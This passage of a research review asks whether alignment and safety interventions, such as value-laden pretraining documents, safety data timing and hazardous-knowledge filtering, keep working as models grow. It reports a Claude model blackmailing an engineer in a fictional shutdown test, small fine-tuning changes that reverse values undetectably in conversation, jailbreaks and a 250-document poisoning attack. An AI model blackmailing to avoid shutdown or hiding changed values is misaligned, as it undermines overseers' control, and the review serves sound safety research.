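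In a model with 26 billion parameters, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following choices by 34 points after ordinary fine-tuning, but by only 8 points after reinforcement learning on the same task. When the model reasoned before answering, the effect was moderate, and reinforcement learning weakened it only slightly. The model sometimes quoted the charter in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. Changing the type of post-training can therefore remove most of an effect at the same model size, though this result doesn't establish that it did so in OpenAI's reasoning model.

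A small amount of contrary fine-tuning data can also weaken trained-in behaviour. A model with about 110 billion parameters, trained on 190 million tokens about the charter, followed it in 90% of conflicts. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the resulting model followed the charter in only 13%. In conversation, the two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking the model about its values would not have revealed the change.

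Geodesic Research, the organisation behind the original study, has since accepted that alignment pretraining is "not a one-size-fits-all solution" when a model goes through production post-training. It now uses such documents to prepare a model for reinforcement learning, and plans to test how well this protects against bad habits learned during that stage. Its main test model, which it considers about as capable as o4-mini, has 120 billion parameters, with 12 billion active for each token.

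### Anthropic's more successful documents

Anthropic has reported better results with different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing an engineer in a fictional test scenario where the model faces shutdown. They continued training a base model on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have, and on stories about AI systems that act accordingly. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

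Anthropic also tested whether the benefit survives reinforcement learning, using a model in the same class as Haiku, its smallest line. Versions trained on the constitution documents started with better scores than a version that wasn't, and stayed ahead throughout. This result is compatible with OpenAI's because Anthropic's reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, while OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to technical problems. The two companies' findings on blackmail also partly agree, since OpenAI's aligned documents helped there too.

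The content of the documents may explain part of the difference. OpenAI's documents came from test questions and showed an AI making the right choice in each situation, while Anthropic's described a whole character and gave the reasons behind its choices. When Kutasov and colleagues tried the narrower approach, fine-tuning a model on scenarios similar to their tests, the model behaved better in those tests but not on a separate, broader assessment.

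Stories about good AI may help only larger models. Tice and colleagues tried about 880 million tokens of fiction with kind and reliable AI characters, which worked much less well than their scenario documents. They suggest that a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be unable to apply lessons from everyday fiction to high-stakes decisions. Anthropic saw a significant improvement from only 14 million tokens of stories. But it based its stories on its constitution and tested them differently, so model size is only one possible reason for the difference.

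Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but Kutasov and colleagues say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Geodesic Research says the published account is too brief for others to replicate and doesn't test whether the documents' effects survive reinforcement learning that encourages bad behaviour.

### Studies that vary the size of the model

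A few experiments compare the same safety intervention at several model sizes. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) inserted a verdict, "safe" or "unsafe", after roughly every hundred words of pretraining text. The model learns to label its own output as it generates text and to stop after an unsafe passage. Their main model had 1.7 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens, and they repeated the comparison at 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters.

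At each size, one model had the verdicts in both pretraining and post-training, one had them only in post-training, and one never had them. The researchers tried to force harmful answers, for example by writing the first words of a compliant reply for the model to continue. At every size, the attacks succeeded least often against the model with verdicts in both stages. This is the most direct evidence that a safety intervention in pretraining keeps helping as models grow, though only up to 4 billion parameters.

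The benefit of including verdicts in pretraining may shrink as models grow. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model trained on verdicts in both pretraining and post-training recognised 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model trained on them only in post-training. But the post-training-only models improved rapidly with size, so Li and colleagues suggest that larger models might need the verdicts in only a later part of pretraining.

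The protection also depends on the developer's control over later training. In the main tests, the researchers mixed a few of their own examples into any further fine-tuning and prompted the model to give its verdict. Without these two measures, attacks after fine-tuning on harmful examples succeeded 79.5% of the time, compared with 7% with them.

Baines and colleagues found that midtraining on documents about ship dispatchers had no influence on a model with 4 billion parameters, even with 50 million tokens. It did influence models with 12 billion, 27 billion and about 110 billion parameters.

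Some charter rules appeared in the midtraining documents but not in the fine-tuning examples. The documents raised the rate at which models followed these rules from 26% to 37% at 27 billion parameters, and from 19% to 53% at 110 billion. This could mean larger models generalise better from documents, but the largest model came from a different family, and most conditions had only one seed.

Trained-in behaviour doesn't always become steadily more or less reliable as models grow. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, taught models that bad behaviour belongs to a special training mode, marked by an invented word. They then fine-tuned the models on harmful advice with that marker and tested them without it. In a model with 120 billion parameters, the method cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour outside the advice topics from 41% to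 17%. The result did not hold reliably in models of the same family with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters.

A researcher who tested only the two smaller models might conclude that the effect emerges with scale, while one who tested only the two larger models might conclude that it vanishes. O'Brien and colleagues instead suspect that the method is sensitive to training settings. Settings that work at one model size may fail at another, as learning rates can in ordinary data comparisons.

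Indirect evidence also suggests that values relate to one another in similar ways in small and large models. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measured how similarly models represent 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. The patterns of similarity between values had an average rank correlation of 0.84 across models with 7 billion to 32 billion parameters. Small models might therefore help to predict which other values will change when a developer trains on one. But the representations only roughly predicted the effects of fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.45, and the study didn't include midtraining.

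### An experiment that would isolate scale

The two main studies fill opposite corners of a simple grid.

| | Conversations and preference pairs | Reasoning-focused reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | Tice and colleagues | Missing |
| Large model | Missing | OpenAI |

Testing the missing combinations of model size and post-training would separate their effects. If the benefit disappears in a small model after reinforcement learning, size isn't needed to explain OpenAI's result. If it disappears in a large model after ordinary post-training, size probably matters. Both results could occur, or the effect of reinforcement learning could depend on size.

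The comparison needs at least three sizes from one model family, with the same documents inserted at the same point in training and making up the same share of the data. At each size, researchers should train one version with aligned documents, one with misaligned documents and one with an equal amount of neutral text. They should tune the training settings separately for each size and use several seeds. They should also run every evaluation before and after post-training, because the effect of the misaligned documents changed sign between those stages.

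The evaluations also have to work on the smallest model, which may be too weak for a long agentic task but could still be tested on short conversations that look nothing like the training documents. The researchers should compare odds as well as percentage points, so that a large model with few failures doesn't appear unaffected just because it has little room to improve.

Training on the documents would take relatively little compute. For a 32-billion-parameter model, a stage of 1 billion tokens takes about 2 × 10^20 FLOP, less than 1% of the compute for one of the original 6.9-billion-parameter models. Open base models such as Olmo 3 already exist at 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, so nobody would have to repeat pretraining. Most of the compute would go to reinforcement learning, which would have to be repeated for every size, dataset and seed.

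## Whether conclusions about training order carry over

Tice and colleagues spread their documents about AI throughout base training, while OpenAI added its documents at the end. Developers who have chosen their data still have to decide when in training to use it, and they usually test that on small models too. Results about order may not carry over from a small run, because they depend on the run's length and how the learning rate changes during it, and developers usually change both for a larger model.

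### Why order could matter

Later training steps can make a model forget what it learned in earlier ones, so it tends to retain recent text better. This is a reason to save the best data for last. A longer run has more steps in which the model can forget a given passage, but a larger model may forget less because it has more room to store new material alongside the old.

The learning rate is a reason not to save the best data for last. Most schedules lower it almost to zero by the end of training, to reduce random jitter in the parameters. Text read at a tenth of the peak rate moves the parameters roughly a tenth as far, so the model may learn little from the best data if it comes last. Larger models usually train at lower rates, and longer runs often use different schedules, so the best compromise between early and late placement can shift.

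What a model learns first may also shape how it learns from later text. A model that learns a concept of a trustworthy assistant early might relate later text about good and bad conduct to that concept. If a small model, or one trained only briefly, can't learn the concept in time, putting text about trustworthy assistants early in training would help only the larger model.

### The best data and a falling learning rate

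Earlier tests had found little benefit in ordering training text from worst to best. In *How Learning Rate Decay Wastes Your Best Data in Curriculum-Based LLM Pretraining*, Luo, Sun and colleagues (2025) investigated why, using models with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 30 billion tokens of web text. With a constant learning rate, sorting the text by quality gave a clearly lower loss on good text than shuffling it. Most of that advantage disappeared when the learning rate decayed almost to zero, and longer or deeper decay left less of it.

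To fix this, they keep the learning rate constant and average the parameters of the last six checkpoints, which removes jitter without shrinking the steps. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks.

| Learning rate | Shuffled text | Worst to best | Effect of sorting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout training | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Constant, then falls near the end | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
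| Constant, with averaging | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

Benchmark scores don't follow the loss exactly, and the best sorted run beats the best shuffled run by only 0.39 points, which could be chance. The gain was 1.2 points in a more realistic test that used 29 billion tokens of lightly filtered text followed by 5 billion tokens of better text. *Puro-2B* (2026) has since used the method in its production recipe.

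Luo and colleagues tested only one model size, but a more elaborate order from earlier studies, which sorts the text within several successive blocks, lost its advantage in their experiments. They attribute this to larger scale and a higher learning rate, but since both changed, either could be responsible.

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) found that changing the learning rate schedule reversed which data schedule worked better, with the model size held constant. A 630-million-parameter model first trained on 200 billion tokens of web text, then on 21 billion more that included a fixed amount of mathematics. If mathematics makes up 10% of that second stage, it can fill the last 10% of the stage, make up half the data for the last 20%, or make up a quarter of the data for the last 40%. Starting earlier with a mixture gave the lower loss on mathematics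 when the learning rate fell throughout the stage, but pure mathematics at the end gave the lower loss when the rate stayed constant.

The same reversal appeared in a second model, a mixture-of-experts model with 3 billion parameters. In both models, the best schedule kept the learning rate high after the mathematics data was introduced and lowered it only near the end. The exact settings carried over less well. Lowering the rate as soon as the data was introduced beat a constant rate in the 630-million-parameter model but lost to it in the larger one. The two models also differed in architecture and length of pretraining (200 billion tokens against 40 billion), so size may not explain the difference.

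The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar interaction. Adding more curated data in the last 10% of training gave the best score when the learning rate had stayed constant until then. The same change put the score slightly below the baseline when the rate had been falling all along.

*How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) suggests on theoretical grounds that the best order also depends on the skill. In its simplified model, random errors in the training text do less harm the earlier they occur, because later training reduces their effect. The harm from errors read u units of time before the end of training is proportional to (u + 1)^(−(2 − 1/β)), where β describes how quickly the useful patterns in the data become rarer. If β is 2, errors read 3 units before the end do an eighth of the harm of errors read at the end, and errors read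 99 units before the end do a thousandth. The cleanest text should therefore come last if the batch size is constant.

If the batch size instead grows optimally, the timing of the clean text makes no difference for skills held back mainly by noise, but the clean text should still come last for skills held back by slow learning. Zhu and colleagues think general knowledge often belongs to the first group and mathematics to the second, so a test on general benchmarks could miss an effect of order that would appear on mathematics. They trained a 600-million-parameter model and a 15-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, and their method improved average scores by 3.3 and 5.3 points. But these tests compared batch-size schedules, so they don't show that the predictions about data order hold in language models.

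*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* found that models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters did better after fine-tuning if pretraining had kept the learning rate constant rather than lowering it. A developer who compares data orders under a falling rate and tests only the base model may therefore be using the wrong schedule for the fine-tuned model.

Some curricula work instead by making training updates less noisy, which seems to matter mainly in small models. Elgaar and Amiri found that their models went through the same phases of learning whatever the order of the text. In models with 14 million to 70 million parameters, random order gave noisier updates than the curricula did, but the differences in stability were smaller in larger models, up to 1 billion parameters. Consistent with this, the accuracy gain from the curricula in the same experiments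 had vanished by 410 million parameters. Reversing one of the curricula removed much of its benefit, so the benefit did not come only from grouping similar texts together.

### Predicting where the best data should go

By 2024, developers commonly saved their best data for the end of training. That year, Blakeney and colleagues reported gains from giving selected subjects a larger share of the data in this last stage. But developers disagreed about when the stage should begin. One 2024 study got its best results by using high-quality data for the last 40% of training, while the developers of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model used theirs for only the last 5.7%.

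In *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025) propose a way to calculate where in training to place the best data. They take a finished model, measure its loss on every batch it trained on, and plot the losses in the order of training. The lowest point of this re-evaluation curve shows which part of training the model retained best, and they predict that the best data should go there.

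The curve is predictable because the weight decay in AdamW, the usual training algorithm, shrinks the parameters slightly at every step. The final parameters are therefore a weighted average of all the updates, and older updates gradually lose weight. How far back the average reaches, as a fraction of the run, is

τ = batch size / (learning rate × weight decay × training tokens)

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, text that appears a fraction t of the way through training has a weight proportional to (1 − t) × e^(−(1 − t)² / (2τ)). The first factor reflects the falling learning rate, and the second reflects forgetting. The table shows these weights as a percentage of the highest one. Training 15 times longer with the other settings unchanged lowers τ from 0.3 to 0.02.

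| Position in the run | Weight, short run (τ = 0.3) | Weight, run 15 times longer (τ = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 0% |
| 50% | 99% | 1% |
| 75% | 68% | 61% |
| 90% | 30% | 91% |
| 99% | 3% | 12% |

The peak moves from 45% of the way through the short run to 86% of the way through the long one, so a developer who copied the short run's best position would put the good data where almost all of its effect is lost by the end of the long run. The real peaks come somewhat later than these weights suggest, because an early update also becomes less useful as the rest of the model changes. Bergsma and colleagues correct for this with a second factor, t^m, and fit m to small models.

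Adjusting the weight decay to keep τ constant avoids most of the shift. With the same τ and 20 training tokens per parameter, the curves had nearly the same shape from 111 million to 3.3 billion parameters, a thousandfold range in compute. A formula fitted at 111 million parameters predicted the shapes at 3.3 billion with a correlation of about 0.98.

Bergsma and colleagues tested the placement itself at two sizes. At 610 million parameters, they trained ten models on 50 billion tokens each, placing 5 billion tokens of code-rich text in a different tenth of each run. Under all three learning-rate schedules they tried, the best tenth was where the curve was lowest. When the learning rate dropped sharply 70% of the way through, the best place was just before the drop.

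They also took a 3.9-billion-parameter model trained on 900 billion tokens and trained it on another 18 billion, placing a short block of mathematics-rich text either halfway through this additional training or at the end. Placing it halfway through gave better results at all three learning rates, though the differences were small. *Straight to Zero* (2025) had already found that models whose learning rate falls to zero best retain text seen slightly before the end of training.

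The method may also explain an apparent effect of scale. The developers of Llama 3 found that finishing training on school mathematics problems greatly helped their 8-billion-parameter model but not their 405-billion-parameter model. Bergsma and colleagues point out that the larger model's final stage lasted only about three training steps, at a learning rate that was already tiny, so the model could hardly have learned from it. The larger model may also have had less left to learn from such problems. Nobody has retrained it with a longer final stage to test these explanations.

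### When to introduce safety data

The best time to introduce safety data also depends on the goal. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They trained one model only on text classed as safe. For three others, they added harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests, starting 0%, 20% or 60% of the way through training. Until then, those models were also trained only on safe text.

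For one set of models, the researchers also scattered a special marker through the harmful training text. A search method called SafeBeam can then drop any draft answer in which the model is likely to produce the marker next.

| Goal | Best time to start |
|---|---|
| Fewer harmful answers with ordinary sampling | After 20% to 60% of training |
| Fewer harmful answers with SafeBeam | From the beginning |
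| Resisting attack text optimised against the model | After 20% or 60% |
| Answering harmless requests | The earlier the better |

For models further fine-tuned on harmless mathematics problems, the paper's abstract gives the best starting point as 20% to 60%, while the caption to the detailed results gives it as 0% or 20%, so only 20% is in both. The base model trained only on safe text was the least safe with ordinary sampling, perhaps because it had never learned to recognise harmful requests.

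A later start also meant less safety data, since the researchers did not compensate for the shorter period. Models that started on safety data at 60% of training had only 240 billion tokens left. Their good results with ordinary sampling could mean that the timing was better or that less safety data was enough. All the models were the same size, so the study can't show whether the best starting point would be different for a larger model.

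### Teaching values from the first token

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested timing at two scales. They wrote a constitution of 35 articles on topics such as honesty, harm and privacy. A language model inserted comments, averaging 53 tokens each, into about 10% of the training documents, half of them harmful and half harmless by volume. Each comment is a first-person reflection on how the preceding text relates to the constitution. The same marker introduces these comments and, later, the assistant's replies in conversation.

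The researchers trained five versions of each model. One had no comments, one learned nothing from the harmful documents, one had comments throughout training, one had them only in midtraining, and one had them in both. For the midtraining version, they brought back the commented documents at the end and trained only on the comments, so it would learn from the same comments as the version that had them throughout. They then trained all five versions on 300,000 example conversations written in the style of the comments.

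The tests included two-option moral dilemmas about AI, which the training data did not target, and four-option questions in which only one answer follows the constitution. The researchers also measured how often eight sets of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training, obtained harmful answers. The table shows how much better the version with comments throughout did than the version with comments only in midtraining.

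| Test | 1.7 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 3 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| AI-risk dilemmas | About 4 points | 19 points |
| Hard constitution questions | About 7 points | 14 points |
| All constitution questions | Ahead | Ahead by a similar amount |
| Jailbreaks | Level or slightly behind | Level or slightly behind |

On the dilemmas, a developer who had trained only the smaller models would have concluded that the comments hardly mattered, whatever their timing. Even the small model trained with comments throughout did only about 2 points better than the one trained with none, compared with 18 points at the larger scale. The comments helped at both scales, so the effect grew with scale rather than reversing.

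The study can't show that model size caused the advantage to grow. The larger models had 1.8 times as many parameters, but they also had a different architecture and were trained on five times as many tokens and about five times as many comments. Two scales are too few to tell whether the advantage would keep growing, level off or shrink in still larger models. The larger runs used about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, and Grok 4 used about 55,000 times as much.

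Each version was also trained only once. The growth on the dilemmas is large enough that chance is unlikely to explain it, but the growth on the 217 hard constitution questions is less certain. With that many questions, one model's score has a standard error of up to 3.4 points. If the errors were independent, the change in the gap between two scales would have a standard error of up to 6.8 points, about as large as the 7-point growth. The true error should be somewhat smaller because the models answered the same questions.

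The better choices on the dilemmas also depended on post-training, appearing only when the example conversations matched the style of the comments, a match the researchers call persona binding. With that match, the lead lasted through further training on chemistry questions, although all versions got worse. The same chemistry training raised the success rate of one set of jailbreaks from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and early training on the comments gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 safety examples brought the rate back to about 2%. The researchers have not tested whether the values survive reinforcement learning.

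### Why another study found that late training was enough

Tice and colleagues drew nearly the opposite practical conclusion from their 6.9-billion-parameter models. They compared adding documents about aligned AI throughout base training, only during the last 10% or so, and only in a short extra stage that made up the final 1%. After post-training, the model trained on these documents throughout chose the misaligned action 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model trained on them only in the final 1%. The latter was trained on only about a tenth as many of these documents and scored slightly higher on general benchmarks, averaging 47% against 45%.

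Scale alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. Each of Tice and colleagues' models used about 2.5 times as much compute as Minder and colleagues' larger models. If the benefit of an early start grew with compute, it should have been larger than 19 points in Tice and colleagues' models, but it was 2 points.

Differences in the documents and tests are a better explanation. Tice and colleagues' documents closely matched the test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues trained on comments about ordinary web pages and tested on new dilemmas. A model may learn late in training what an AI does in a familiar situation, but need longer exposure before its values carry over to unfamiliar ones. The jailbreak results fit this idea, since post-training teaches refusal directly and comments in midtraining were enough to strengthen it. The results on the constitution questions fit less well, because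 comments in midtraining hardly helped even though the questions test the same 35 articles that the comments discuss.

The two late stages also differed in ways other than timing. Tice and colleagues raised the learning rate again at the start of midtraining. Minder and colleagues let it fall to zero while the model trained on the comments, an arrangement that Luo and colleagues found wasteful. Minder and colleagues' midtraining version also learned only from the comments, not from the documents around them. In a separate test at 1.7 billion parameters, the researchers kept comments throughout training but stopped the model from learning from the harmful documents. Its score on the constitution questions fell almost to that of a model trained without comments. The late version may have been limited in a similar way, although it had already learned from the documents once.

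The study also doesn't show that the first tokens are the important ones. The version with comments throughout was also trained on many of them just before the learning rate began to fall, when a model should retain text well. The two scales used the same batch size, peak learning rate and weight decay, so Bergsma and colleagues' formula gives a τ of about 1 for the smaller model and 0.2 for the larger. In the smaller model, an update from halfway through training should count for about 66% as much as one from just before the learning rate began to fall, compared with only 14% in the larger model. The larger model's gain may therefore have come mostly from comments it was trained on fairly late, unless the early ones changed how it learned everything afterwards.

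### Experiments that would settle the question

Minder and colleagues have released their models and intermediate checkpoints, so the test that needs the least compute is to repeat the 3-billion-parameter midtraining with a higher learning rate and train on the whole documents. The original stage took about 1,900 GPU-hours, compared with 6,300 for a full pretraining run. If the 19-point gap mostly closes, the falling learning rate or the missing document training was responsible. Another training run should include the comments only in its first half, which would show whether early exposure has a lasting effect of its own.

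To separate model size from run length, researchers would need to train the 1.7-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens and the 3-billion-parameter model on 100 billion. At the speeds Minder and colleagues report, testing both timings for each of these two missing combinations would take about 12,000 GPU-hours, less than the 20,000 or so that Tice and colleagues used for a single model. Researchers would also need to adjust the weight decay to keep τ constant, because otherwise the best position could move with run length for reasons unrelated to values.

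The last step is to use both kinds of document in the same model, either throughout training or only near the end, with equal numbers of tokens and identical post-training. Each resulting model should be evaluated on both sets of tests. If late documents about AI improve the answers to Tice and colleagues' questions but not to the dilemmas, the choice of test explains much of the conflict. If they improve both while late comments improve neither, the kind of document matters more than the choice of test. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether the difference is reliable, and adding a stage of reinforcement learning would show whether it lasts in a finished assistant.

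## Whether removing dangerous knowledge works better or worse in larger models

Developers can also try to make a model safer by leaving text about hazardous subjects out of its training data. A model that has never read about such a subject should be unable to help someone misuse it, even if that person gets past its training to refuse requests. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Unlike the quality filters that Mohri and colleagues tested, a safety filter often removes well-written text.

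A larger model might use fragments and related text to work out what such a filter removed, in which case a test on a small model would overstate the protection. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from the occasional French phrases in its English training documents. But a larger model would also have learned more from each missing document, so the filter might put it further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. The small-model test would then understate the protection.

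### Removing documents or single tokens

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford found that filtering worked better in larger models. They tried to remove medical knowledge, rather than dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology, because the models they could train were too small to show dangerous skills. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the larger ones trained on proportionally more text.

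They compared two kinds of filter. A document filter drops every document that a classifier labels as medical. A token filter identifies medical tokens within a document, using the words on both sides to decide whether, for example, "virus" refers to a disease or a computer program. The model then isn't trained to predict those tokens, which are either left visible as context or replaced with a placeholder.

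The token filter is more precise than a document filter. About 77% of documents contained at least one medical token, but the document classifier labelled only 18% as medical, and only half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter therefore misses scattered medical passages and removes a lot of harmless text. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering could raise the loss on medical text by the same amount as document filtering while doing less damage to performance on biology.

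At 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens caused an effective compute slowdown of more than 7,000 times on medical text, compared with about 30 times for document filtering. The slowdown grew with model size for both methods. The filtered 1.8-billion-parameter models also scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions. After chat training, models with token filtering answered health questions correctly at most a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

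### How a loss becomes a slowdown

Rathi and Radford calculate the slowdown in three steps:

1. Train a model on filtered data with compute C_f and measure its loss on medical text.
2. Train unfiltered models of several sizes and draw a curve of their medical loss against compute.
3. Find the compute C_b at which that curve reaches the filtered model's loss. The slowdown is C_f / C_b.

A slowdown of 7,000 means that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as the filtered model with 1/7,000 of the compute. The number is large partly because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. As an invented example, suppose the unfiltered model has a loss of 2.50, and that its loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), where C is compute. The slowdown is then the filtered loss divided by the unfiltered loss, raised to the power 1/0.05, or 20.

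| Loss of the filtered model | Typical probability of the correct token | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 1 in 12 | 1 |
| 2.96 | 1 in 19 | 30 |
| 3.89 | 1 in 49 | 7,000 |

The slowdown in the last row is more than 200 times the one above it, but the typical probability is only about 2.5 times lower. With an exponent of 0.10 instead of 0.05, the same losses would give slowdowns of about 5 and 84.

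The slowdown can also grow while the gap in loss stays the same. If filtering always added 0.2 to the loss, the slowdown in this example would be 2.7 when the unfiltered loss was 4.0 and 4.7 when it was 2.5.

The figure of 7,000 also appears to involve extrapolation. The smallest model, with 61 million parameters, used about 1/900 of the largest model's compute, so the matching unfiltered model would be smaller than any in the series. Loss may also exaggerate the effect of token filtering, because training never rewards the model for predicting medical tokens. Exam scores and written answers avoid this problem, but smaller unfiltered models did too badly on them for a comparison. The evidence that filtering improves with scale therefore comes from loss, and only one model size provides evidence that it removes usable medical knowledge.

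### Why the gap grows with model size

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, 2026) found the same trend in language models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They removed text on cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, but kept text on virology. As the models grew, the filtered ones fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the removed subjects but stayed close on everything else.

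The researchers suggest that small models mostly learn general patterns of language, which they can learn just as well from other text, while larger models learn more about the subject itself and so lose more when it is missing. The researchers trained only one model per method at 2 billion and 5 billion parameters, and measured only loss.

In both studies, more text was removed from the data of larger models. Roland and colleagues' largest models had 100 times as many parameters as their smallest, and the filter removed roughly 100 times as much text from their data, so either change could have widened the gap.

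In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) varied model size while keeping the amount of training data constant. They trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, each on about 315 billion tokens. Removing viral proteins from the training data raised the loss on viral proteins, and the increase was greater at each larger model size. The loss on other proteins hardly changed. Model size is the likely cause of the growing increase, although the team trained each model only once.

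They also tested how well the models ranked mutations by their effects. The table shows how much the rank correlation with laboratory results improved from the smallest model to the largest.

| Proteins tested | Improvement, unfiltered | Improvement, viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Non-viral | 0.232 | 0.231 |

Filtering had a statistically significant effect on the viral score only at 650 million and 3 billion parameters, so a test at 150 million would have missed it.

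The filter's effect varied widely between viruses. Retroviruses accounted for about 78% of the rise in loss in the 3-billion-parameter model, while for some other families the filter had almost no effect on the mutation test. Proteins also differ from text, where one document can explain a principle that applies to many others.

Fine-tuning on permitted data restored part of the missing ability. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered 3-billion-parameter model on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, which stayed 0.091 ahead.

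Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The cost rose with model size but stayed below $80 even for the largest model, which needed about 0.4% of its pretraining compute. As a share of pretraining, the fine-tuning needed for recovery grew with model size, whereas Rathi and Radford found that it shrank. The two results may be compatible, because Rathi and Radford's larger models also had longer pretraining, so a smaller share could still be a larger amount of fine-tuning.

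### Tests on biological and other weapons knowledge

Two 2025 studies filtered text much closer to the dangerous knowledge at issue. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, the same scale as Tice and colleagues' experiments. Their strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list related to biological threats, which was about 8% of the pretraining documents. Another version kept more harmless text by sending suspicious documents in the midtraining data to a classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training.

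The main test was WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological weapons but not dangerous in itself. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right, so O'Brien and colleagues removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model scored each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, but they matched the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

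The filtered models were also hard to teach the missing material. They scored below the unfiltered model through most of a test with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens. This was over ten times as much fine-tuning as the best earlier safeguards had withstood, though it still took little compute. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable text to be harder to get than the compute, since the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make.

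Models trained on filtered data still did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer in the prompt. A model with a search tool could therefore make up for much of what it never learned. Larger models are generally better at using new information in a prompt, so this weakness of filtering could grow with scale even if the gap in memorised knowledge also grows. The researchers studied only one model size and left the effect of scale to future work.

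In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) filtered information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of training data. They compared filtered and unfiltered models of a "medium" size that they did not specify. Filtering lowered accuracy on hazardous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would give 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points above chance, which they report as a 33% reduction. They found no significant drop on tests of harmless knowledge, code or prose.

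The unfiltered model knew so little that even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only 8.7 points. We therefore can't infer from this result how much the same filter would lower the score of a model that would otherwise answer 70% of the questions correctly. Chen and colleagues did not test whether prompts or fine-tuning could bring the knowledge back.

They found that a classifier's test score is a poor guide to its value as a filter. A large language model given written instructions was the best at recognising hazardous documents in an artificial test set. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher on hazardous questions.

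### When a few documents get through

No filter catches everything, and the missed documents may matter more as training data grows. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many harmful documents are needed to implant one simple unwanted behaviour. The study trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mostly on about 20 tokens per parameter, with three seeds per setting. At every size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The number needed could still vary between 100 and 250 across sizes, but that variation is small compared with the roughly 20-fold growth in training data.

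Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Keeping the percentage fixed would have put about 5,400 documents into the largest run. The behaviour would presumably have appeared, but the test would not have shown that 250 documents were enough. A safety limit set as a percentage on the small model would therefore allow about 20 times too many documents in the large one.

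Individual facts may follow a similar rule. Under Gu and colleagues' power law, a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the training data needs only about 30% fewer mentions of a fact to learn it.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) concludes that larger models need more accurate classifiers for the same protection. For example, suppose one document in 10,000 is hazardous, and a model learns something dangerous after seeing 250 hazardous documents.

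| Documents in the collection | Hazardous documents | Share the filter can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 1,000 | 25% |
| 200 million | 20,000 | 1.25% |
| 10 billion | 1 million | 0.025% |

A filter that misses 5% of hazardous documents would protect the first model but not the other two. If the researchers tested it only on the first model, they would not see the problem.

One weakness of this argument is that the documents in the poisoning experiments all taught the same simple behaviour, while a scientific field consists of many facts and skills. 250 random documents would therefore teach only a little of the field. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether the behaviour survives post-training, and they found that further training on clean data gradually weakened a similar behaviour.

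There is also some direct evidence against it, at least for small models. Rathi and Radford used the same token classifier at every model size, and it disagreed with their reference labels on about 11% of tokens. Filtering still became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion parameters, so the text the classifier missed had not begun to narrow the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

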